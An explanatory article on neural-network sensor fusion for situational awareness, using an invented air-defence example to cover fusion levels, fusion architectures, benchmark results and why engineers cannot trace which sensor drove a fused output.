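# Neural networks for sensor fusion in situational awareness: why engineers cannot trace sensor inputs to outputs, and what is proposed

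## What sensor fusion and situational awareness are

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate that is better than any single sensor could give. Air-defence crews, ship navigators and driverless cars all depend on it. Engineers used to write the rules for combining the data themselves. Increasingly, they train a deep neural network to do it, which means a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the network's outputs fit known examples. Such a network can take in data from three sensors and output a description of the situation, such as a hostile aircraft approaching, without its engineers being able to tell how the data led to that result. *A Systems Engineering Perspective on AI Test and Evaluation* (Raz, Blasch and Chang, 2024) describes this difficulty.

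The following example and its numbers are invented. An air-defence post has a radar, a camera and a radio receiver, all covering the same stretch of sky. A neural network takes in data from all three and gives each approaching aircraft a threat score between 0 and 1. If the score goes above 0.5, an alarm sounds and an operator, the person who uses the fused picture to decide or act, has to respond. The components are fairly ordinary. For instance, *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) presents a deep network that combines radar with a directional microphone to detect and classify drones outdoors.

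### Why engineers combine sensors

Every sensor misses some things. In *Multimodal Data Fusion*, Lahat, Adalı and Jutten (2015) call each way of acquiring information about something a "modality" and observe that one modality rarely gives complete knowledge of it. Cameras have limited range and work badly in fog or poor light. A radio receiver detects only transmissions, so it cannot detect a drone flying a stored route in radio silence. According to *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), early counter-drone systems relied on radar or radio methods alone and had high false-alarm rates, partly because small drones reflect little of the radar signal and partly because of interference from the surroundings.

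The gain from combining is easiest to see when two sensors measure the same quantity. Suppose the radar puts an aircraft at 1,000 metres with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 metres, and a range estimate from the camera puts it at 1,030 metres with a typical error of 20. If the two errors are independent and neither sensor is biased, the most precise weighted average gives each measurement a weight in proportion to one over its squared error:

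$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

The radar gets a weight of 0.8 and the camera 0.2. The fused range is 1,006 metres, with a typical error of about 8.9 metres, slightly less than the radar's error alone. The formula shows how much the camera contributed to the result.

Often the sensors measure different quantities, so combining them gives a fuller description. The radar supplies the range and speed, and the receiver identifies the kind of transmitter on board. Combining sources can also produce information that neither has alone. For example, a computer can work out depth by comparing the views from two cameras a short distance apart.

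Sensor fusion is hard because the sensors are so different from one another. Radar times the echoes of its own pulses, a camera records light, and a radio receiver measures signals transmitted by others. Their data are, respectively, lists of ranges and speeds, grids of pixels, and signal strengths across radio frequencies. A typical radar measures range precisely but angle poorly, while a single camera image gives precise angles but poor range. Fog ruins the camera's data and barely affects the radar's. Sampling rates can also differ greatly. In *Deep Learning for Situational Understanding*, Chakraborty, Preece and colleagues give the example of a GPS sensor that takes one reading a minute and a microphone that takes 16,000 a second, or 960,000 sound samples for every GPS reading.

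Some of the data comes from people. Fusion specialists call this "soft" data, and call data from sensors "hard". A spotter's phone call about two aircraft flying low and heading north is soft data. It has no sampling rate or stated error, but it may be the best evidence available. The wider practice of combining both kinds is usually called "information fusion".

Before these data can be combined, a person or program must decide which of them come from the same object, a step called data association. If the radar picks up four echoes and the camera shows three specks, the system must match specks to echoes, and a wrong match can produce a high-confidence estimate of an aircraft that isn't there.

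### The levels of fusion

The JDL model is the standard way to separate problems like locating one aircraft from problems like working out what a group of aircraft intends. It is named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a coordinating body of US military laboratories, whose data fusion subgroup drew it up in the late 1980s. Steinberg, Bowman, White and colleagues, who between them built and revised the model, tell its history in *Perspectives On Information Fusion* (2023), the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion. The first version had four levels, covering objects, situations, threats and the fusion process itself. A revision in the late 1990s added a separate Level 0 for handling raw signals, and Erik Blasch and others later added a Level 5 for the human user.

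The subgroup's original definition of data fusion was long and military, covering positions, identities and threats. Steinberg and colleagues now prefer "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be nearly anything, such as a radio pulse, an aircraft or a battle.

Situational awareness is the human counterpart of sensor fusion. In 1988 Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, gave the definition most people use, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) identifies three stages in it. A person perceives the things around them, comprehends what those things mean, and projects what they will do in the near future. For example, a fighter pilot perceives several aircraft ahead, with their positions and headings. Recognising the arrangement as an attack formation is comprehension, and expecting the formation to split and come in from two sides is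 projection. A novice might perceive the aircraft as well as a veteran does but be much worse at comprehension and projection.

*High-Level Information Fusion Management and Systems Design* (Blasch, 2015) matches Endsley's stages to Levels 1 to 3. The air-defence column in the table is invented.

| JDL level | What it deals with | In the air-defence example | Endsley's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, signals | Patterns in raw data | Picking echoes out of noise | (sensation, which comes before her first stage) |
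| 1, objects | Position, motion and identity of single things | One jet, 12 km out, closing at 250 m/s | Perception |
| 2, situations | Relations among things | Two jets, one escorting the other | Comprehension |
| 3, impacts or threats | Likely actions and their effects | The pair could reach the post in under a minute | Projection |
| 4, process | Managing sensors and processing | Turning the camera towards the pair | none |
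| 5, user | Who gets which information, and how a screen presents it | Choosing what the operator's display shows | none |

Blasch's version also has a Level 6 for managing the whole mission. Levels 0 and 1 make up low-level fusion, which detects, identifies and tracks single objects. High-level fusion begins at Level 2 and estimates relations, intentions or dangers. The post's threat score is therefore a high-level output. Steinberg notes in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that Level 3 was originally called "threat assessment" before the broader "impact assessment" replaced it.

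The line between low-level and high-level fusion is less firm than it looks in the table. In the ISIF history, Steinberg and colleagues call it "perhaps forced" to make the common distinction that low-level fusion works with numbers and high-level fusion with symbols such as "threat" or "intent", since symbolic methods can help identify a target and numerical ones can help assess a situation. The same aircraft can also belong to two levels, as an individual at Level 1 and as a set of related parts at Level 2. Steinberg and colleagues say of the model, "We made it up", and warn against reading the level numbers as a sequence that data must pass through in order.

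That warning matters a good deal for neural networks. Steinberg and colleagues note in a footnote that machine learning may infer a situation directly from measurements, skipping the levels in between. A conventional system normally keeps a list of tracked objects in memory, which an engineer can check after an alarm. A network that computes a threat score directly from echoes and pixels may not contain such a list.

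The two columns also differ in that the levels describe what a machine computes and the stages describe what a person knows. A correct threat score on a screen is an assessment, but it becomes part of someone's situational awareness only when that person has read it and understood what it refers to.

### What a deep neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The calculation runs in layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function $\phi$:

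$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result goes to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" layers, and a network with several of them is called "deep".

A popular activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. For a final score between 0 and 1, designers often use the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number into that range.

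A simplified version of the air-defence network shows what the bend in the ReLU does. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the radar data show an aircraft closing fast and 0 otherwise. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the receiver picks up no identification signal and 0 otherwise. One hidden ReLU unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, so its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output unit multiplies that by 4, subtracts 2 and applies the sigmoid. A fast aircraft that identifies itself scores 0.12, as does a slow one that doesn't. A fast aircraft with no identification scores 0.88, which sets off the alarm.

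When either input is 0, changing the other doesn't affect the score, but changing both from 0 changes it a lot. An effect that depends on two or more sensors jointly and belongs to none of them alone is called an interaction. A plain weighted sum can't produce an interaction, because if neither input changes the sum separately, changing both at once can't change it either.

Here the weights were easy to pick by hand. In a real network there may be millions, and training sets them. The engineers collect labelled examples, which for the air-defence post would be recordings of past approaches, each with a label of 1 if the aircraft turned out to be a threat and 0 if it didn't. The weights start out more or less random. For each example the training program computes the score $p$ and compares it with the label $y$ using a measure of error called the loss, commonly

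$$L = -\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

For a real threat, a score of 0.12 gives a loss of about 2.1 and a score of 0.88 gives about 0.13. The program then works out which way to change each weight in the network to lower the loss, and moves it a small step that way. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Nobody tells the network what an escort is, or that radio silence is suspicious. If anything in the finished weights corresponds to those ideas, it is there because it helped to lower the loss.

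A network with enough weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back some examples and test the trained network on them, a step called validation. Raz and colleagues give the usual split as roughly 80% for training and 20% for validation, so 10,000 recorded approaches would leave 2,000 for validation. A good result on those 2,000 is evidence only about approaches like those recorded. If all 10,000 took place in clear weather, the result doesn't show how the network will perform in fog.

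### Where the data come together

A designer also has to choose at what stage to merge the sensors' data. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion for intelligent vehicles, distinguishes data-level (early), feature-level (intermediate) and decision-level (late) fusion. Features here are the intermediate numbers that a network computes from raw data. They might represent an edge in an image or a rhythm in a radio signal, though often they have no obvious name.

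The review writes decision-level fusion as a chain of steps. An encoder $E$ turns the raw data $D_i$ from sensor $i$ into features, $F_i = E(D_i)$. A decoder $H$ turns those features into that sensor's own conclusion, $z_i = H(F_i)$. Only then does a merging function $G$ combine the conclusions into the final result. Moving $G$ to an earlier place in the chain gives the alternatives:

| Fusion | What merges | The chain |
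|---|---|---|
| Raw-data (early) | The sensors' measurements | $Z = H(E(G(D_1, \dots, D_m)))$ |
| Feature-level (intermediate) | Internal representations, before any decision | $Z = H(G(F_1, \dots, F_m))$ |
| Decision-level (late) | Each sensor's finished conclusion | $Z = G(z_1, \dots, z_m)$ |

Suppose a small drone approaches the post at dusk. The camera picks up a faint speck, the radar a weak echo at the same bearing, and the receiver a trace of a control signal. Under decision-level fusion, each sensor's processor produces its own score, perhaps 0.40, 0.45 and 0.30, and all three vote "no threat". The vote doesn't take into account that the speck and the echo lined up, because no single processor had both. Under feature-level fusion, the camera's part of the network might pass on 64 numbers, the radar's 32 and the receiver's 16, and the later layers work on all 112 together. Those layers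 can treat the coincidence as important, though whether they do depends on the training. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says more generally that once a detector has committed to an object or a track, there are fewer opportunities to recover evidence it missed.

*Sense Smarter, Think Better* (2026), a survey of sensing at the edge of communication networks, rates late merging the most tolerant of inputs that are delayed, degraded or missing. If the camera fails, the system can still combine the conclusions from the other two sensors. Raw-data fusion keeps the richest information about how the modalities relate, but the survey says it places the heaviest demands on data transmission, synchronisation and privacy protection. Feature-level fusion often falls between the two. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says no choice is best everywhere, but its working advice is to merge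 features within a single vehicle or platform and to exchange finished conclusions between platforms. The invented air-defence network follows the first half of that advice and merges data from its three sensors at the feature level.

The word "level" has two independent meanings in sensor fusion. The JDL levels classify fusion by what it estimates, while the terms raw-data, feature-level and decision-level fusion describe the stage at which merging happens. The air-defence network, for example, does feature-level fusion because it merges features, but the threat score it outputs is a high-level estimate in the JDL sense.

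### Who needs to know what

If the score for one aircraft is 0.71 and the alarm sounds, different people mean different things when they ask why. Daniels and Metaxas (2022), in *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding*, distinguish the need for explanations that support a human's final decision from the need for models that engineers can debug. Independent testing is another need, and Raz and colleagues say explanations could help testers as well as developers.

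The fusion engineer, who designs and trains the system, wants to know whether the 0.71 came from the aircraft's speed and heading or from some quirk of the radar that happened to go with threats in the training recordings. Either could produce the same score, but only reliance on the quirk would need repair. The engineer can inspect the network, rerun the case with altered data and spend a week on it, so the answer can be long and technical, provided it is true of the network.

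An independent tester has to judge whether the system is fit for use, so the output's behavior across a range of conditions matters much more than any single alarm. The tester needs to know whether the score would have stayed above 0.5 with the camera fogged, at what distance it becomes unreliable, and which conditions nobody has tried. The answers have to be repeatable, because someone else may need to check them. A person who didn't build the network and may not have access to its weights must also be able to get them.

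The operator has perhaps half a minute to deal with one aircraft. It would help to have some idea of which sensors support the alarm, whether any of them is faulty or contradicts the rest, and how far to rely on the score. Chakraborty and colleagues say that a justification lets a decision maker attach a degree of confidence to a prediction and choose the next step accordingly. They also want people to be able to give a model knowledge that was never in its training data. An operator's knowledge that a friendly flight is due at 14:00 is one example.

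Daniels and Metaxas describe a military case in which an unmanned aircraft with cameras and a radar surveys a region to determine whether enemy forces hold it. The system would identify things a person can recognise, such as vehicles, buildings, weapons and crowds, and send a report to the humans who decide on military action, more surveillance or no action. An analyst with that report can look at the supposed weapons and disagree. An operator could not dispute a list of the 112 features inside the air-defence network in this way, although the engineer might want exactly that list. The National Academies call for AI systems transparent enough to support both human interaction and oversight. At the air-defence post, the operator interacts with the system, while much of the oversight falls to the tester, who may never be present during an alarm.

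## The case for letting a neural network learn the fusion

The formula that combined the radar's range with the camera's needs no training and is much easier to explain than a neural network, because anyone can see that it gives the radar a weight of 0.8. Advocates of learned fusion argue that such formulas work only when somebody can describe the sensors' errors in advance, and that nobody can do this well enough for images, radio signals and text.

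### What hand-built fusion needs

The range formula assumes that the two errors are independent. Suppose instead that both sensors take their time from one clock, and the clock is slightly wrong. The two ranges of a fast aircraft will then tend to be off in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the best weight for the radar becomes

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

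With typical errors of 10 and 20 metres and a correlation of 0.5, this weight is exactly 1, so the best estimate ignores the camera. A system that kept the old weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would report a typical error of 8.9 metres, but its actual typical error would be about 10.6 metres, worse than the radar alone. To avoid that, the engineer has to know $\rho$, which may change with the target's speed or the weather.

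Combining two ranges is the easy case. To treat a camera image in the same way, an engineer would have to specify the probability of every possible image, given the aircraft's type and position, the light and the cloud behind it. A one-megapixel image has a million brightness values, and neighbouring ones depend on each other. For a radio signal, the model would have to cover reflections from every building nearby. For the spotter's phone call, it would have to include the probability that a tired person reports two aircraft when there are three.

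Engineers usually get round this by reducing each sensor's data to something simple before combining anything. For example, in *NavEYE* (2026), a situational-awareness system for ships, a neural network draws boxes around the vessels in a video. A hand-written procedure then compares each box with tracks from the ship's radar and from AIS, the transponder system vessels use to broadcast their identity and position. It scores each possible pairing by how far the bearings and distances disagree, and chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total. An engineer can check every step of this procedure. But the comparison leaves out any shape in the video that is too faint for the network to box, so that shape can't add support to a faint radar return.

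The alternative is to let training find the whole procedure. Naval radar engineers presented this idea as "Software 2.0" at the 10th Military Sensing Symposium, which NATO's Science and Technology Organization lists among its 2023 activities. The name comes from a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, and refers to programs that get their behavior from training instead of written instructions. A radar built this way would use recorded echoes to learn settings that a person would otherwise choose by hand, such as how strong an echo must be to count as a target. If the sensor changed, engineers would need to make new recordings, but they might not have to rewrite the equations.

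### Keeping weak evidence

The vote on the drone at dusk turned scores of 0.40 from the camera's processor, 0.45 from the radar's and 0.30 from the receiver's into "no threat". Suppose that one approach in ten is a threat, so that a score of 0.40 is already well above the starting point. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the three pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each piece:

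$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 7.4 \times 3.9 \approx 19$$

The factor of 6 is the camera's odds of 0.40 to 0.60 divided by the starting odds of 1 to 9, and the other two factors come from the radar and the receiver in the same way. Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of 0.95, so the three processors' outputs together are strong evidence of a threat, even though each output alone is below 0.5.

This calculation is decision-level fusion, since it uses only the final scores. So the common complaint that decision-level fusion throws away weak evidence applies to voting, and to any system that drops low-scoring detections early, but less to a system that passes on every score. The multiplication assumes that the speck and the echo came from one object, so it is wrong if the speck was in the north and the echo in the south. The independence assumption can also fail, because a flock of birds could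 produce both the speck and the echo.

The main technical argument for feature-level fusion is that it keeps the positions and shapes that could distinguish these cases. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* describes it as currently the most widely used approach in multi-sensor fusion, especially for driving.

### One design, step by step

*BEVFusion* (2022) presents a network for driverless cars that combines camera images with data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. "BEV" stands for bird's-eye view. The main difficulty is that a camera image is a flat grid of pixels while LiDAR data is a set of scattered points in space, so it is not obvious which pixels correspond to which points. The network handles this in four steps.

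1. **Encoding.** Each sensor has its own encoder. The camera encoder turns every image into a coarser grid, with a list of features at each position. The LiDAR encoder divides the space around the car into small boxes and computes features for the boxes that contain points.

2. **Projection onto a shared grid.** Both sets of features move onto one overhead map of the area around the car. For LiDAR this is simple, because each point already has a position, and the network only has to flatten the height. A camera feature has a direction but no distance. The network therefore estimates a probability for each of many possible distances and spreads the feature along its line of sight in those proportions. If it gives 20 metres a probability of 0.7 and 21 metres 0.2, the map cell at 20 metres receives 0.7 times the feature and the cell at 21 metres receives 0.2 times. Each cell then adds up whatever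 has landed in it:

$$F_C(\text{cell}) = \sum_{(i,d)\,\in\,\text{cell}} p_i(d)\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature at image position $i$ and $p_i(d)$ is the probability that it lies at distance $d$.

3. **Merging.** Every cell now has a list of camera numbers and a list of LiDAR numbers. The network joins the two lists and passes the map through further layers, in which each new number is a weighted combination of camera and LiDAR numbers from that cell and its neighbours. Including the neighbours helps when a wrong distance estimate has put a camera feature one cell away from where it should be.

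4. **Detection.** A final set of layers, the detection head, computes for each cell how likely it is to hold the centre of a car, a pedestrian or another kind of object. It also estimates the object's size, heading and speed.

Engineers still write the calculation of directions in the second step by hand, using the known positions and lenses of the cameras. The network learns the rest, including the distance estimates and all the weights in the merging layers, from driving scenes in which people have marked the real objects.

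Many earlier designs attached camera features to individual LiDAR points. *BEVFusion* argues that this discards most of the camera data, because only about 5% of camera features coincide with a point from a typical 32-beam LiDAR. A distant traffic cone might cover many pixels but return one laser pulse or none. The overhead map keeps the cone's camera features either way.

### How much accuracy it adds

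The usual measure for such detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. To grade the list, an evaluator starts with the most confident box and works down, counting a box as correct if it is close enough to a real car that no earlier box has claimed. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Recall is the share of the real cars found so far. Average precision is the average of precision $p$ as recall $r$ rises from 0 to 1:

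$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Suppose a street has two cars and the detector outputs three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average precision is about 0.83. If the detector had missed the second car, the average precision would be 0.5. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over classes of object. On nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 city driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR, the mean covers ten classes and four limits on how far a box's centre may be from the object's. A score of 68.5% therefore doesn't mean that the detector found 68.5% of the objects.

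Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, give these figures for nuScenes:

| Detector | Sensors | Where the data merge | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | Cameras | no fusion | 55.0% |
| TransFusion-L | LiDAR | no fusion | 65.5% |
| Late fusion | Both | Finished detections | 66.7% |
| FUTR3D | Both | Features | 67.3% |
| TransFusion | Both | Features | 67.5% |
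| BEVFusion | Both | Features | 68.5% |
| GAFusion | Both | Features | 72.1% |

All four feature-level detectors score higher than both single-sensor detectors, with a lead of 1.8 to 6.6 points over LiDAR alone. But different teams built these networks, with different encoders and training methods, and StreamPETR uses earlier video frames. GAFusion's lead over TransFusion-L could come from the cameras or from better engineering. A controlled comparison would use the same network and change only the sensors.

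*BEVFusion* compares the same design with different sensors. The design scores 33.3% with cameras alone, 57.6% with LiDAR alone and 66.4% with both, so adding cameras to the LiDAR gains 8.8 points. The closest to a matched pair in the table is TransFusion and its LiDAR-only version, TransFusion-L, where adding cameras gains only 2 points. TransFusion-L had a much higher LiDAR-only score (65.5% against 57.6%), which probably left less room for improvement. These averages also don't show how the gain varies with conditions. In rain, which adds noise to LiDAR data, the BEVFusion network scored 10.7 points higher than CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, although those two designs differ in other ways too.

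The late-fusion row is relevant to a different claim, that merging features works better than merging finished results. Cao and colleagues merged the finished results of the camera and LiDAR detectors, using a map of how reliable each sensor is at each place around the car. That scored 66.7%, only 0.6 points below FUTR3D. On the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in things like an object's size and speed, late fusion scored 69.9 and FUTR3D 68.0. The better feature-level networks beat late fusion on both measures, but merging features isn't enough by itself, because the network also has to be well designed.

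In the same paper, Cao and colleagues ran the camera detector and the LiDAR detector separately over 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8% of them, LiDAR alone found another 22.4% and the camera alone 8.6%. Only the camera found 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks, which fits the idea that cameras help most with small things. A perfect rule for merging the two lists of detections could reach 68.8% of the objects. Neither detector found the other 31.2%, and merging features could matter most for any of those that left a weak trace in both sensors. Many of them may be impossible for any method to detect, though, since both detectors missed 58.3% of objects beyond 50 metres.

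### Does the case extend to situations and threats?

All of these figures concern low-level fusion, and good object detection doesn't show that a network can also judge intent. *Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence for Sensor Data Fusion* (2021), to which Erik Blasch contributed, argued that learned methods could work out where and when (object assessment) if they had suitable data, but could not derive "the why and for whom" (threat and impact assessment). For those higher levels, it favoured models that people build from expert knowledge of causes.

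Since then, the advocates have largely shifted their hopes for high-level fusion to language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Multimodal ones also accept images. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) explains why they attract armed forces. Conventional software agents need every source in the same coordinates and with consistent labels, and they raise an alert only under conditions that somebody foresaw and coded. When sensors disagree, such a system probably displays only the most confident one. A language model can take in a radar track written out as text, a weather report and a phone call together, even if they conflict. Experiments are needed to show whether it assesses them well, and the public ones so far are small, and most use inputs that are not close to raw sensor data.

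*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested situational awareness in wargames with 424 multiple-choice questions about terrain, the identity and position of units, the balance of forces and the overall situation, all drawn from replays of real matches. Human players scored 79.9 overall, and the best of four multimodal models, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. Doubao-v1 was fairly close to the humans on the relative positions of units, at 71.3 against 80.1. On complex situation analysis, the humans scored 85.9 and the best model 37.5. The questions test Levels 1 to 3, but the game software had already turned the battlefield into a tidy display, so the models had no noisy sensor data to combine. Much stronger models have come out since mid-2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

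Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five language models written values from air-quality and other indoor sensors, along with the safety limit for each, and asked whether there was a danger and what to do. The 60 scenarios were synthetic. When one sensor was over its limit, the models compared the numbers almost perfectly. In 20 of the scenarios, several sensors were high but none was over its limit. One had carbon monoxide at 56 parts per million against a limit of 70, with carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapours also at about 80% of their limits. A workplace safety rule adds up these fractions and treats a total above 1 as a concern, and here the total is 3.23. The models typically listed each reading as within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe.

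Their scores in those 20 scenarios ranged from 0 to 0.21 out of 1 on whether precautions were needed. Iqbal calls these lower bounds because the marking scheme was strict, and DeepSeek still scored 0.59 for the actions it recommended. The rule is also meant for substances with similar effects on the body, which is doubtful for this mixture, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a general model will combine readings without being asked to. Where people already know the right rule, they can combine the readings with one line of arithmetic.

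The most encouraging result comes from small airports without control towers, where pilots coordinate by announcing their positions over the radio. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on labeling situations as normal or dangerous from radio transcripts and weather reports. On 94 synthetic scenarios reviewed by experienced pilots, the models typically scored above 0.85 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across both labels. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "dangerous" would have scored about 0.40. The task is high-level because the danger lies in how the aircraft relate to one another, but the test used only two sources, both text.

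Darrell and colleagues also gave a multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one real recording from Half Moon Bay, California, this time with flight tracks and an aeronautical chart. The model correctly identified an aircraft that had failed to give way. But in the transcript, the other pilot complains about traffic turning in front and threatens to abandon the landing. The model could have found the conflict from the radio calls alone, so the case doesn't show that the flight tracks helped.

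In a Brazilian study from September, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for air-force image analysts. It finds relevant passages in technical manuals, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. On a ten-question test about antennas and electromagnetic waves, the assistant got 8 right in 7.1 minutes when it gave only answers. It took 20.3 minutes when it had to justify each one. Four analysts using only the manual took 26.5 minutes on average. Three of them got all ten right and the fourth got 8. Dantas and colleagues describe the system as matching the human score, but the human average was 9.5. The study is further from military practice than its setting suggests, because the test measured how well the system finds and uses written doctrine. It involved no sensor fusion at either level and no threat assessment.

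*DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a system much more like the air-defence post's, which combines several kinds of sensor to detect drones and classify their intent. But the intent results come from simulated flights, and Bayizere presents the work as a design and a research plan, not a validated system.

### Too few labelled threats

A basic objection to learning threat assessment is that there are very few real attacks to learn from. Suppose the air-defence post has recorded 10,000 approaches, of which 20 were real attacks. A network that always outputs "no threat" would be right 99.8% of the time. An 80/20 split leaves 16 attacks for training and 4 for validation, so each missed attack in validation adds 25 percentage points to the measured miss rate. The labels are uncertain too. A person can mark the cars in a driving scene by looking at it, but if an aircraft turned back before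 reaching the post, nobody may ever find out what its pilot intended.

The 2021 paper to which Blasch contributed names collecting, preparing and labelling data as the first challenge for machine learning in fusion. *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (2026), which deals with chemical, nuclear, explosive and similar threats, cites the shortage of good datasets as one reason for a different approach. Its system uses probabilities informed by expert knowledge and classified up to 95% of threats correctly in simulation. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) reports 93% accuracy using explicit rules for combining evidence about an aircraft. These hand-built systems are serious alternatives to learned threat assessment because they can work where there are hardly any past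 attacks to train on.

Advocates have two main replies, and one is simulation. A simulator can produce as many attacks as the engineers want, and because the software sets each aircraft's goal, every label of intent is correct. Generated data can also be partly real. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) used an image generator to add fire and warning signs to frames from a real ship's camera, and tested how well multimodal models recognised them. Engineers could also produce training examples this way.

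Someone has to write the simulator, and the network can learn its simplifications. If every simulated attacker flies straight at the post, a network can learn that flying straight is what makes an aircraft hostile, and it may then give a low score to a real attacker that circles first. Simulating radar and camera data also requires models of the sensors, which advocates of learned fusion say are too hard to write. They reply that generating a plausible image of a known aircraft is much easier than inferring the probability of a threat from an image, as hand-built fusion must. That helps with the sensors, but the simulator's designers still have to guess how the enemy will behave.

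The other reply is pretraining, which means first training a network on a large general collection of data so that it needs few examples of the actual task. The airport study supports this, since its models had no additional training and saw at most six worked examples in their instructions. In *SALUTE* (2026), adapting an existing language model to defence texts raised its scores on all eight question-answering tasks tested. Li (2026), in *AviationLMM*, proposes pretraining a single model for civil aviation on voice, radar tracks, other sensor data and text, but this is still a research plan.

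Pretraining helps least with events that the pretraining data hardly covers. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios, and all of them did best on conventional wars between states, probably because history books and doctrine cover those thoroughly. There would be no such literature on a new kind of drone attack. Armed forces may have better evidence, but Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security restrictions keep most technical details and test results for automated military planning systems out of public view.

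## Why the path from sensor to output is hard to trace

A fusion network can do well in accuracy tests even if the people who built it cannot explain any particular output. Raz, Blasch and Chang (2024) see this as a major challenge for high-level fusion. Tests may cover how well and how quickly the network works, but fusion engineers "often lack insight into how sensor inputs are transformed into outputs". The article's example is a network that takes data from three sensors and outputs a situation, much like the invented air-defence network. Readers are asked to imagine this network, and the article reports no experiment on one, so it doesn't measure how bad the problem is.

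They list four things that are hard to know once training is over:

- which sensor's data contributed more to the output
- how much data the engineers would need to offset a future imbalance in the data
- what the network is for and who should use it
- how far the data carry labels for association, showing which measurements came from the same object

Good records would tell engineers what the network is for, which they could not learn by inspecting its weights. The contribution of each sensor is a different kind of unknown, because engineers have the entire calculation that produced the output and still cannot tell what each sensor contributed. This unknown matters most for safety. Cao and colleagues argue that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, has no basis if nobody can state where a detector relies on which sensor.

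### What an engineer can see

An engineer with access to a neural network can see everything inside it, even though people often call such networks black boxes. When the air-defence alarm sounds, the engineer can print all 112 features from the three sensors, every weight, and the output of every unit in every layer. If the first layer after the merge has 100 units, it has 11,200 weights and 100 biases, and the engineer could check any of the multiplications by hand.

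The engineer can tell from those numbers that, say, unit 37 output 2.4 and the final score was 0.90, but not what unit 37 responds to or how much of the 0.90 came from the receiver. Unlike the range formula, which has one fixed weight per sensor, a fusion network applies thousands of weights to each sensor's data, and their effect changes with the other incoming data. Cao and colleagues describe the learned weights that decide how far to trust each sensor as "neither characterized nor auditable".

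The fusion may not happen in any identifiable place. Islam, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks*, noted that most designers join the sources' data into one long list and feed it in, so the fusion happens "somewhere in the network", spread over many units.

### How the calculation mixes the sensors

At the first merging layer, the contributions are still separate. Before its activation function, each unit computes a sum with a part from each sensor:

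$$z = z_{\text{radar}} + z_{\text{camera}} + z_{\text{receiver}} + b$$

If the parts are 3, 1 and 1 and the bias is −1, the sum is 4. The next layer receives only the 4, which parts of 2, 2 and 1 would also have produced with the same bias. An engineer could keep a separate record of the parts. That record would stay exact all the way to the output if the later layers only multiplied by fixed weights and added, but they also apply activation functions, which make it inexact.

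A ReLU unit that receives 0.6 from the radar, 0.6 from the camera and a bias of −1 outputs their sum, 0.2. Removing either sensor's input lowers the sum to −0.4 and the output to 0, so each sensor seems to account for the whole output. Whether the output is above 0 depends on all the inputs together, and a real network has a great many such units feeding into one another.

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting sensor information as "entangled". Its method for separating the information is to run the network once with all the sensors, record which units are on, and hold those settings fixed. The rest of the calculation is then only multiplication and addition, and it splits exactly by sensor, apart from a remainder that the frozen network outputs even with no sensor data. In driving scenes, this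 remainder still picked out some vehicles, because the on-off settings carried information about the scene and all the sensors had jointly produced those settings.

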